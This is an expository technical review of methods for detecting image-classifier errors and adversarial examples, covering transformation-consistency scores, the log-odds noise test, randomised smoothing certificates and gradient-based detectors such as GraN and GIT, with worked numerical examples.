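To check the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and tested whether the size of the displacement separated right from wrong answers within each group. The average AUROC over 84 runs was 0.515, barely better than guessing. The test is incomplete because it holds only the margin fixed, not all the logits, but the copies seem to have little room to help. Adding displacement and label stability to a statistical model based on the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.003.

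The consistency score also did worse than softmax confidence at detecting ordinary errors in every family of classifiers:

| Classifiers | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer trained on the task | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, only the last layer trained on the task | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| 14 networks fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

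The test took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run. It did not help detect confident errors, where an additional warning would be most valuable. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin. Stronger transformations made the test perform worse. At the highest of five strengths, the AUROC of the consistency score on the CIFAR-10 networks fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

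These results are less favourable than the small gains that Bahat and colleagues reported. The transformations and datasets differ, but the choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy, because Kalita and Singh also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks and it did not beat softmax confidence. Of the scores based on transformed copies, only the average confidence over mirrored and shifted copies beat softmax confidence, with 0.939 against 0.920. On another set of 13 classifiers, the two tied at 0.865.

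Part of the reason may be that a measure of disagreement doesn't show whether the transformed input supports or contradicts the original answer. Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.70 in its answer. If its confidence in that answer rises to 0.95 on the mirror image, the mirror image supports the answer. If it falls to 0.45, the mirror image contradicts it. The absolute change is 0.25 in both cases, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is even higher when the mirror image supports the answer (0.32) than when it contradicts it (0.13). Averaging the confidences on the original and the mirror image does separate the two cases, since the average rises to 0.825 in the first and falls to 0.575 in the second.

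### Where confidence is misleading

The condition for redundancy can fail if corruption in the input has raised the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. Two images may then have the same logits, one because it shows a cat and the other because of noise, and a transformation that removes noise will affect them differently.

On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, Kalita and Singh found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 and that the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur was the most useful single transformation, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. It seems to have helped by partly removing the noise. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the transformed copies generally helped more where the classifier was more overconfident.

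This is hard to use without knowing the corruption in advance. On blurred images the consistency score did about 0.04 worse than the margin, so relying on it everywhere would make some results worse. Kalita and Singh also trained a detector on confidence and consistency together. The consistency measures improved its AUROC on noisy images by only 0.002 when it was trained on every kind of corruption except noise, but by 0.067 when its training included other types of noise.

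Adversarial examples are the other exception, and Kalita and Singh had predicted this before running the experiment. They used projected gradient descent, an iterative attack that starts from a random point near the original image, on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks:

| Largest allowed change, out of 255 | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Change in internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
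| 4 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

An AUROC of 0.023 means that attacked images almost always had higher confidence than unattacked ones. The consistency score did far better, though it performed less well as the attack became stronger. This fits the suspicion of Xu and colleagues that mild transformations are best at exposing small changes. The last column measures how far the transformations move the features just before the network's final layer. This measure was the best of the three at every attack strength, so comparing only the final outputs seems to discard useful information.

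### Errors that stay the same

A consistency test can't detect an error if the classifier gives the same wrong answer after every transformation. Kalita and Singh found many such errors in a set of retinal scans with four possible diagnoses. One network classified only 63% of the scans correctly, but on average it kept its original answer on 91% of the transformed copies. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.693 on this dataset, compared with 0.778 for softmax confidence.

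Much of the problem came from the training data. Drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. The network recognised 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Kalita and Singh then created the same problem in CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The classifier recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time, but it gave 82% of the transformed copies the same answer as the original image.

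The fault here lies in what the classifier learned about the frequency of the classes, not in the images, so a transformation has nothing to remove. Correcting the logits does help. The correction adds ln(test share/training share) to each class's logit, where the shares are the fractions of the test and training data that belong to that class. For drusen this is ln(0.25/0.08), or about 1.1. Across all the networks tried on the scans, the correction raised the share of recognised drusen cases from 14% to 53%. It removed only about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency, and the rest is unexplained.

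### Predicting stability without making copies

Kalita and Singh use the limit on when an answer can change to certify new images as stable without transforming them. They first take a sample of images, which need no labels, apply the six transformations to each, and record √2 times the largest displacement for each image. With 1,000 images and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, they use the 951st smallest of these values as a threshold. They then certify a new image as stable if its margin is above the threshold.

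If a new image comes from the same source as the sample, the chance that it is certified and the classifier's answer still changes is at most 5%. The answer can change only if the image's value is at least as large as its margin, which for a certified image is larger than the threshold. The value is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, and only the top 50 are above the threshold.

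In practice, such failures occurred in no more than 0.3% of images in any run, but the rule was very strict. It certified only 23% of images on average, and about 1% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the others. The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified answer can still be wrong. It also holds only if the new images come from the same source as the sample.

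### Invariance and accuracy across classifiers

Consistency is more informative about whole classifiers than about single images. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) compared 150 ImageNet classifiers on eight test sets, including sketches, blurred photographs and artistic renderings. Its measure, effective invariance, is zero if the answer changes and otherwise the square root of the product of the two confidences. The cat outputs, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.85, would score 0.87, while an answer that stays the same with a confidence of 0.40 both times would score only 0.40.

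Classifiers with higher effective invariance under rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 on the test sets where Deng and colleagues compared measures. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A low divergence should go with high accuracy. It did on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the correlation was −0.86, but on three harder test sets the correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13. Classifiers often spread their probabilities almost evenly over the classes on hard images, and two nearly even outputs have a low divergence even if the answers differ, as in the example of the near-guess between cat and dog.

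Average confidence alone also correlated less well with accuracy on the harder sets, as did a measure that only checked whether the answer stayed the same. So the combination seems to carry information about accuracy that neither part has alone. This does not show that effective invariance would find the errors of a single classifier, because a generally better classifier could be both more accurate and more stable without its few errors being any less stable than its correct answers.

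Deng and colleagues also found that a given classifier's accuracy and effective invariance rise and fall together across different corruptions. They suggest using this relationship to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. Kalita and Singh tested a different score, the consistency score, and their results are less encouraging. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a standard accuracy estimate based on softmax confidence was off by 4.9 percentage points on average. Replacing softmax confidence with the consistency score increased the average error to 12.4 points.

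### Does training on transformed images make the test useless?

Most image classifiers are trained on mirrored, shifted or otherwise altered copies of their training images. If this training made a classifier ignore a transformation completely, applying that transformation would never change its output, and the test would give no information about whether to trust it.

*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) gives a reason to expect something close to this. If training reduces the error to almost zero on all the altered copies, the network must give the same correct answer to every copy of an image. But this argument applies to the training images, while a consistency test has to work on new ones, where the classifier makes its mistakes.

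Bahat and colleagues found no such effect in their CIFAR-10 comparison, described earlier. Their ImageNet results with mirror images also come from a classifier trained on mirrored copies. They conclude that such training does not affect the test's performance, which is a broad claim to base on one comparison with one transformation.

Other experiments suggest that training with a transformation makes classifiers more stable under it, but not completely stable. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without a transformation. In all but the first layer or two, the features of networks trained with the transformation changed less when it was applied. However, *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (Hernández-García, 2019) found that the internal activations of trained networks are not robust to the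 transformations commonly used in training.

The stability also depends on how similar the images are to the training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), training on shifted images made networks more stable mainly for images prepared the same way as the training images. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar result for networks trained on rotated images of digits or clothing. Their outputs varied little when new images from the same source were rotated, but a lot when the images were of a kind not used in training.

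This could even help a consistency test, since stable outputs on familiar images mean fewer false alarms. The benefit is less clear for errors on images from the same source as the training images, because those wrong answers may become more stable along with the correct ones. Nobody seems to have measured this for a wide range of transformations.

The test becomes useless if a classifier is invariant to the transformation by construction. If a classifier averages its outputs over a picture and its mirror image, for example, both versions produce the same average, so the divergence is zero for every picture, whether the answer is right or wrong. Anyone who averages this way to improve accuracy therefore has to run the mirror test on the separate outputs before averaging.

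## Why random noise can undo an adversarial change

Unlike a smoothing filter, which may remove an adversarial change, random noise leaves the whole change in the image and adds to it. Even so, noise usually weakens a wrong answer on an attacked image much more than a right answer on a normal one. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses this difference to detect attacked images.

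### The log-odds test

Suppose the classifier predicts class y. For each rival class z, the log-odds are the rival's logit minus the logit of the predicted class:

L_z(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x)

The log-odds L_z(x) is negative for every rival class z, because y has the largest logit. The test adds noise η to the image, computes the log-odds again and records the gain, L_z(x + η) − L_z(x). It repeats this many times with fresh noise and averages the gains.

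Some rivals gain more than others even on good images. A noisy cat may look a little more like a dog, but hardly more like a truck. Roth and colleagues therefore measure the mean μ and standard deviation s of the gain on clean training images, separately for each pair of classes. They then standardise the average gain:

S_z = (average gain − μ) / s

The test flags the image if S_z exceeds its threshold for any rival. The rival whose S_z exceeds its threshold by the most is the test's estimate of the original label.

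Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that the logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 2 and 1. Over the noisy copies, they average 3.4, 2.6 and 1.1. Relative to cat, the log-odds of dog rise from −2 to −0.8, a gain of 1.2, and those of truck rise from −3 to −2.3, a gain of 0.7. If the average gain on clean cat images is 0.3 for dog, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.2 for truck, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised gains are 3 for dog and 1 for truck. With both thresholds at 2, the test flags the image and suggests dog.

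In this example, cat still has the largest average logit after the noise, so the image has not returned to the generalisation region. The test needs only a movement in the right direction, which is much less than condition (B) requires. When Roth and colleagues added noise to attacked images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other rival but never became the largest, so a test that required the true class to become the most probable would have failed.

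The method adds noise from three distributions (uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli, which takes only two values) at several strengths. It makes 256 noisy copies of the input for each combination of distribution and strength, then takes a majority vote over the combinations. Using only the best combination, with fewer copies, worked almost as well and ran about ten times faster.

### Detection and correction

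Roth and colleagues attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 2 steps on ImageNet. They set the thresholds on held-out clean and attacked images, aiming for a false alarm rate below 1%.

| Classifier | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
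| CIFAR-10, 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, five networks | 0.3% to 1.9% | 99.6% to 99.9% |

A small model, trained separately for each predicted class, corrects the label by predicting the original class from the standardised gains of all the rival classes. With this correction, the wide residual network classified 92.7% of attacked images correctly, up from 2.6%. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 96.2% to 96.0%.

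The correcting models had trained on images from the same attack, so other attacks test the method more fairly. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the 7-layer network, the test caught 91.6% of attacked images with 4.8% false alarms, and accuracy after correction was 77.9%. Feature squeezing did slightly better on that attack but much worse on projected gradient descent. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that an attack designed for the log-odds test later exposed flaws in it.

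A simpler version also works on medical scans. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) trained classifiers to separate healthy from diseased chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. They added noise to each scan eight times, took the median change in the output and flagged the scan if that median exceeded twice the standard deviation on clean scans. Across three networks and four attacks, this caught 94.8% of attacked scans with 3.0% false alarms. The task is easier than on ImageNet because there are only two possible answers, so any change that moves the output away from the wrong answer moves it towards the right one.

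Those averages leave out failed attacks and scans the classifier had misclassified before the attack. On chest X-rays, one network's detection rate averaged 99.1% with these exclusions and 86.1% when Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska counted all 624 test images. The best noise level also depended on the attack. For DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, the best standard deviation was 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the other attacks, it was between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on the network and the type of scan.

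### Noise in 3,072 dimensions

Part of the explanation is geometric. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and adding random noise moves it a step in a random direction. If the step has length ℓ, the squares of its n coordinates add up to ℓ². Because the direction is random, each square has the same average, ℓ²/n, so the step typically moves the image about ℓ/√n along any one direction. For a CIFAR image, √n is about 55.4, so the image moves only about 1/55 of the step's length in any direction chosen beforehand.

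An attacker puts the whole step into the direction that leads most quickly to a wrong answer. If the decision boundary is flat and 0.2 away, an attack of length 0.2 reaches it, but a random step would typically need a length of about 11. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers, and for others whose boundaries are not too curved, a random step must typically be about √n times as long as the attack, where n is the number of input dimensions. They also predicted that an attacker limited to m randomly chosen dimensions would need a change √(n/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. On four networks, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of this prediction, even when the attacker could use only a hundredth of the dimensions.

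Clean images can therefore tolerate noise far larger than a successful attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use the same geometry to infer the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. If a linear classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, its boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23, from the clean image. The noisy copies are typically 5.54 away. A 1% error rate in noise therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy.

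In Ford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most test images lay close to this prediction, and two-dimensional slices through image space often showed an almost straight boundary. They conclude that one can explain why adversarial examples exist without assuming a strangely shaped boundary.

### Why a flat boundary is not enough

The geometry explains why noise hardly affects clean images, but if the boundaries were flat, noise shouldn't help with attacked images either. Suppose the logits are linear. The log-odds of the true class on a noisy copy are then L(x) + w·η, where η is the noise and w is a fixed vector of weights. If the noise has a mean of zero, w·η is zero on average, so the average log-odds don't change for either clean or attacked images, and the test detects nothing.

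Random noise can be larger than an adversarial change and still remove very little of it. An attack that alters each of 3,072 values by 0.01 has a length of 0.55. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 has a length of 1.66, but it typically moves the image only 0.03 along the attack's direction, about 5% of the attack's length, and half the time that movement makes the attack slightly stronger. These figures don't support Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's more intuitive explanation, that noise destroys the adversarial change because it is large compared with the change, though small compared with the image.

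Even if the boundary were flat, some noisy copies of the attacked image would cross back to the true class. If the attacked image lies 0.05 beyond the boundary and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of the copies cross back. This share is always below half because the attacked image itself is on the wrong side. The noise can change the average log-odds only if the logits are nonlinear in the input.

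The second-order Taylor expansion shows how much curvature is necessary. For a small noise vector η,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼηᵢηⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope along dimension i and the Hessian H is the table of second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The slope terms vanish, because each ηᵢ has a mean of zero. If the noise values are independent with variance σ², the product ηᵢηⱼ averages zero when i and j differ and σ² when they are the same. Only the diagonal of H remains:

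average gain ≈ ½σ² (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ) = ½σ² tr(H)

The sum of the diagonal is the trace of the Hessian. It is positive if the log-odds of the true class curve upwards overall, so that moving either way along a typical direction raises them.

In the example of the altered dog picture, the log-odds gained 1.2. With σ = 0.1, the trace would have to be 240 to produce that gain. Spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions, that is 0.078 per dimension, so moving 0.1 along one of them would raise the log-odds by only 0.0004 through curvature, too little to notice in a two-dimensional slice. Noise adds up these small effects from thousands of directions, so the nearly straight boundaries that Ford and colleagues drew are compatible with a large average shift towards the true class.

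The expansion is reliable only for weak noise. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero except where the pieces meet. For these networks, the relevant quantity is the average bending over the region the noise covers.

### What surrounds an attacked image

A positive trace corresponds to an attacked image sitting in a thin pocket of the wrong class, surrounded by the true class. Roth and colleagues first ruled out another explanation, that attacked images are just unusually close to the decision boundary. Attacked images were slightly further from the boundary on average, at a distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27 for clean images.

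They also found that, at the standard attack strength, the distance from an attacked CIFAR-10 image to its original was only 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. This makes the original class the most likely one to gain from noise. They then moved away from attacked images in random directions at right angles to the attack. Averaged over many such directions, the probability of the true class rose on both sides, leaving a cone-shaped region where it was low. This average doesn't show what happens along each direction.

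*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) defines an image's persistence as the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep its class. The paper followed a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an attacked version that the classifier called an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply where the line crossed the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat, points at equal distances on either side would have the same persistence, so it must curve so that more of the nearby space is on the goldfinch side. Over many attacks on goldfinch photographs, the attacked images had about a thirteenth of the clean images' persistence on one network and a third on another.

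Their results for handwritten digits suggest that the effect depends on the kind of network:

| Digit classifier | Persistence, clean images | Persistence, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer, light regularisation | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 64 channels | 0.81 | 0.09 |

On the single-layer network, which allows little curvature, attacked images were more stable than clean ones. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes needed to attack such a network. That may be part of the reason, but a lack of curvature would also remove the drop in persistence.

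The goldfinch example also shows that the noise must be the right strength. As the noise increased, the true class became the most common answer again, but only over a narrow range of strengths before unrelated classes replaced it. In some of the other examples, the true class never became the most common answer again. Other disturbances reveal a similar instability. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports it when part of the image is covered.

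More direct evidence comes from measuring the boundary's curvature. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found that near clean images the boundary is flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. On average it bends away from the clean image and around the wrong class, which is the shape that the noise test needs. (One table in the paper has the signs reversed, presumably by mistake, since the detector built on this finding relies on the signs in the text.)

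That detector estimates the average curvature from second derivatives, without running the classifier on noisy copies. On ImageNet, it separated clean from attacked images with over 95% accuracy for one network, and it recovered the original label for 92%, 88% and 74% of attacked images on three networks. Its accuracy fell when the adversarial changes were two or five times as large, because curvature near the image gives little information about curvature further away.

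A more recent study supports the finding on curvature but not the idea of an isolated pocket. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for directions in which the boundary is close, each at right angles to the ones before. Over up to 50 such directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. The wrong classes therefore occupy large connected regions near the image. "Pocket" and "cone" describe how such a region looks on average from random directions, but an attacker can use dozens of other directions.

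Paiton and colleagues also found that in ordinarily trained classifiers, the boundary tends to bend around the wrong class, although at every boundary point it curved the other way in some directions. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. By the trace formula, this should make the log-odds test less sensitive on adversarially trained classifiers, even though they are harder to attack.

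### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also replace the classifier's answer instead of testing it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a classifier on many copies of an image with Gaussian noise and return the most common answer. They prove that no attack within a certain distance can change this majority answer. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the guaranteed radius is

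R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The worst case, which is the one used in practice, is that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. An attacker could change every value in a CIFAR image by almost 3 steps out of 255, or a single value by 163 steps, and the classifier would still label most noisy copies of the changed image "cat". The noisy copies lie about 27.7 from the image they were made from, which is 43 times the radius.

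An attack of length d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The proof covers every classifier that answers "cat" on 90% of the original cloud. The one that loses the most cat votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of cat votes falls to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), which reaches one half at d = 0.64. The others keep at least as many votes, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how the network works.

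p_A is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from a sample of noisy copies. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 100 copies in a sample, they can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.933, which limits the certified radius to 0.75 when σ is 0.5. They used 100,000 copies for most certificates, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They also trained the networks on noisy images, because a normally trained classifier hasn't learned to recognise images with so much noise.

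With noise of σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier classified 67% of clean images correctly, and for 49% its prediction was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 2, the best certified accuracy was 19%. More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate.

Smoothing also gives a precise condition under which noise restores the right answer on an attacked image. If the majority answer on the clean image is right and has a radius of 0.64, it is also right on every attacked version within that distance. Comparing the classifier's ordinary answer with the majority answer would then expose every successful attack of that size. But anyone running the test has only the attacked image, and a radius computed from it doesn't show whether the clean image met the condition. Curvature matters here too, because smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves all its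 answers unchanged, as Cohen and colleagues show.

Like Kalita and Singh's certificate, this one guarantees only stability. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a dog that the classifier calls a cat on 90% of noisy copies gets the same radius of 0.64 as a real cat that it calls a cat equally often. A classifier that answered "cat" to every input would always have an unlimited radius. On inputs far from the training data, wrong answers can be just as stable as correct ones. Cohen and colleagues could report certified accuracy only because they had labels for their test images.

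*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) notes that research has rarely connected certificates for individual inputs with generalisation. It derives a bound on the error rate of majority-vote classifiers that also holds under attacks within a certified radius. The bound limits how often the classifier is wrong across the whole data source, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

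## Measuring the response with gradients

Most of the tests so far compare the classifier's final outputs. But Kalita and Singh found that, on attacked images, changes in the network's internal features separated bad inputs from good ones better than changes in its output did. This suggests looking inside the network. Two related detectors, GraN and GIT, do this with gradients, which are also computed during ordinary training.

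### GraN

In a training step, the network processes a labelled image, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the softmax value of the labelled class y. Backpropagation then works from the output back to the input to calculate the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

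In *GraN*, Lust and Condurache (2020) use the same calculation to test an answer:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and note the predicted class y.
2. Smooth the image with a Gaussian filter and run the classifier on the smoothed copy.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss between y and the output for the copy.
4. Backpropagate the loss to the weights, but leave the weights as they are.
5. In each layer, add up the absolute values of the gradients. This sum is the layer's L1 norm.
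6. Feed the norms to a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the original answer is wrong.

If the classifier assigns the original answer a probability of 0.95 for the copy, the loss is 0.05. At a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.20 and the gradients are usually much larger. Large gradients mean that the weights would have to change a lot before the network assigned the original answer a high probability for the copy. Lust and Condurache interpret this as a contradiction between the answer and the network's computations.

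Lust and Condurache designed GraN for autonomous driving, where memory and computing time are limited. On a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, GraN needed 35 parameters, compared with 307,266 for LID, an earlier detector that compares an image's activations with those of 100 stored images. Each detector was trained on the same kind of error it was tested on. On ordinary errors, GraN had an AUROC of 0.893 on CIFAR-10 and 0.919 on SVHN, compared with 0.873 and 0.835 for LID. On handwritten digits, LID did better in all seven tests. Lust and Condurache suspect that a network needs only a few features to recognise digits, so an attack that changes those features leaves little in the network that conflicts with the wrong answer.

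They also say that smoothing improves GraN but is "not essential". In a later paper, *Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples*, Lust and Condurache (2022) ran GraN without smoothing. Performance fell most on noisy images and, among attacks, on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which make very small changes that a filter can remove. Without smoothing, GraN is no longer a consistency test, because it uses only the original image.

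### GIT

GIT (gradients and invariance transformations) applies GraN's procedure to four transformed copies of the image, made with a Gaussian filter, a Wiener filter, a median filter and an autoencoder. Each transformation has its own "stream", with its own gradient norms and logistic regression. Another logistic regression combines the streams' outputs into a single probability. Lust and Condurache also describe an identity stream, which leaves the image unchanged, but none of their classification experiments shows what it contributes.

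Their reasoning distinguishes three cases:

- The image is inside the generalisation region. The transformations keep it there, the classifier's answer stays the same, and the gradients are small.
- The image is outside, and at least one transformation moves it inside. The copy then gets the right answer, which contradicts the original one and produces large gradients in that stream.
- The image is outside, and one stream gives no useful signal. Other streams may still give one, and the final regression can learn which of them to rely on.

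This is condition (A) together with the relaxed form of (B). The list omits the case where every copy stays outside the region and keeps the same wrong answer. In that case, the formula for the last layer's gradient shows what the detector can measure.

### What the last layer's gradient contains

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activations h from the layer before, plus a constant. The cross-entropy loss for class y can be written in terms of the logits as

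loss = −z_y + ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is p_k, the softmax value of class k. The loss also contains the term −z_y, which adds −1 to the derivative when k = y. The derivative of the loss is therefore p_y − 1 for the predicted class and p_k for every other class. The gradient with respect to z is the vector p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 for class y and 0 everywhere else.

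Each weight connects one activation hᵢ to one logit z_k, so its gradient is the slope for z_k multiplied by hᵢ. The L1 norm adds the absolute values over all classes and activations:

L1 norm = (1 − p_y + sum of the other p_k) × ‖h‖₁ = 2(1 − p_y) ‖h‖₁

Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. The last step works because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_y.

In GraN and GIT, y comes from the original image, while p and h come from the transformed copy. Suppose the classifier labels the original "cat" and the copy's activations have a norm of 10. If the classifier gives the copy a cat probability of 0.95, the gradient norm is 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1. If the probability is 0.30, the gradient norm is 14.

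So the last-layer norm is proportional to the probability that the copy does not belong to the original class, and to the size of the activations. Calculating it requires no backpropagation. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the absolute change in confidence, it distinguishes a copy that supports the original prediction from one that contradicts it. If a confidence of 0.70 on the original rises to 0.95 on the copy, the norm is 1, and if it falls to 0.45, the norm is 11 (again with activations of 10).

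But a wrong answer that doesn't change under the transformation leaves little signal in the last layer. If the classifier calls a dog a cat and still gives "cat" 0.95 after smoothing, the gradient norm is 1, the same as for a real cat with the same confidence and activation size. More streams don't help if the classifier stays confidently wrong on every copy.

For an untransformed image, p_y is the softmax confidence. The last-layer feature of GraN without smoothing therefore contains softmax confidence, as does GIT's identity stream. Some of these detectors' performance may come from softmax confidence rather than from moving an image back into the region.

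To check that GraN's success didn't come from smoothing alone, Lust and Condurache's 2022 paper compares it with a baseline that smooths the image and uses only the change in the predicted class's softmax value. Averaged over ordinary errors and three kinds of noise, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.761 and GraN 0.892. They take the difference as confirmation that the gradients matter. However, the baseline ignores how confident the classifier is. Drops from 0.95 to 0.93 and from 0.40 to 0.38 are both changes of 0.02, although the second answer is much more doubtful. The factor 2(1 − p_y), computed on the smoothed copy, is 0.14 in the first case and 1.24 in the second. The softmax value on the smoothed copy would have been a better baseline for testing whether gradients are necessary.

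### What earlier layers add

Backpropagation starts from p − e_y and multiplies it by further factors at each layer. If the classifier gives the copy the same answer as the original input, with a probability close to 1, then p − e_y is close to zero and the gradients usually remain small in every layer. The later factors can enlarge a small gradient, but if p − e_y is exactly zero, all the gradients are zero.

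They could still add information about which other class gained. Write w_k for the list of last-layer weights that produce the logit of class k. The error that passes back from the last layer is then

p₁(w₁ − w_y) + p₂(w₂ − w_y) + …

Suppose the classifier uses similar weights for cats and dogs but very different ones for trucks. If 0.65 of the probability shifts from cat to dog on a transformed copy of a cat picture, the error passed back to earlier layers is smaller than if the same amount shifts to truck. The norm of the last layer's gradient is the same in both cases if the activations have the same size.

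In practice, this extra information seems to help very little. Lust and Condurache compared GIT with a version restricted to the last layer, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary errors, the restricted version had an AUROC of 0.873 and the full version 0.872. Across all the noise and attack tests, their AUROCs differed by at most 0.005. The full version did clearly better on only one set of out-of-distribution images. If the same is true of other networks, GIT could skip backpropagation in almost all cases and record only p_y and the activation norm for each copy.

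An earlier experiment on GraN gave less consistent results. The 2022 paper divides the layers into ten consecutive groups and trains a detector on each. In some tests, nearly every group did as well as all ten together, as expected if they carried much the same signal. In others, only one or two came close, or all ten fell well short. The best group varied from test to test without any pattern.

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) question the usual explanation for gradient-based detectors, which is that an out-of-distribution image produces large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle it. The gradient for a single image describes only how to change the output on that image, which doesn't require learning anything general. They therefore designed another score whose loss also includes training images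 from every class, so that fitting it would require a real mapping from images to classes. If the usual explanation were right, the earlier layers should have been especially useful for this score. But the AUROC was 0.787 with gradients from all layers and 0.925 with gradients from the last layer alone.

### GradNorm and the Mahalanobis detector

Besides GraN, Lust and Condurache compared GIT with two detectors developed mainly for other purposes.

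GradNorm comes from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It makes no transformed copy and measures the gradient on the original image, usually in the last layer only. Its loss compares the output with a uniform target, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The same derivation as before then gives

L1 norm = (|p₁ − 1/C| + |p₂ − 1/C| + …) × ‖h‖₁

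The norm's interpretation in GradNorm is the reverse of that in GraN. A large norm means that the output is far from uniform, which is used in GradNorm as a sign of a familiar image. With three classes and an activation norm of 10, an output of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) gives a gradient norm of 12.3, while (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) gives 6.3.

The uniform target suits out-of-distribution detection because unfamiliar images tend to have flatter outputs and smaller activations, both of which lower the score. With the predicted class as the target, a flatter output raises the score through 2(1 − p_y), while smaller activations lower it through ‖h‖₁. Huang and colleagues found that, with this target, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily.

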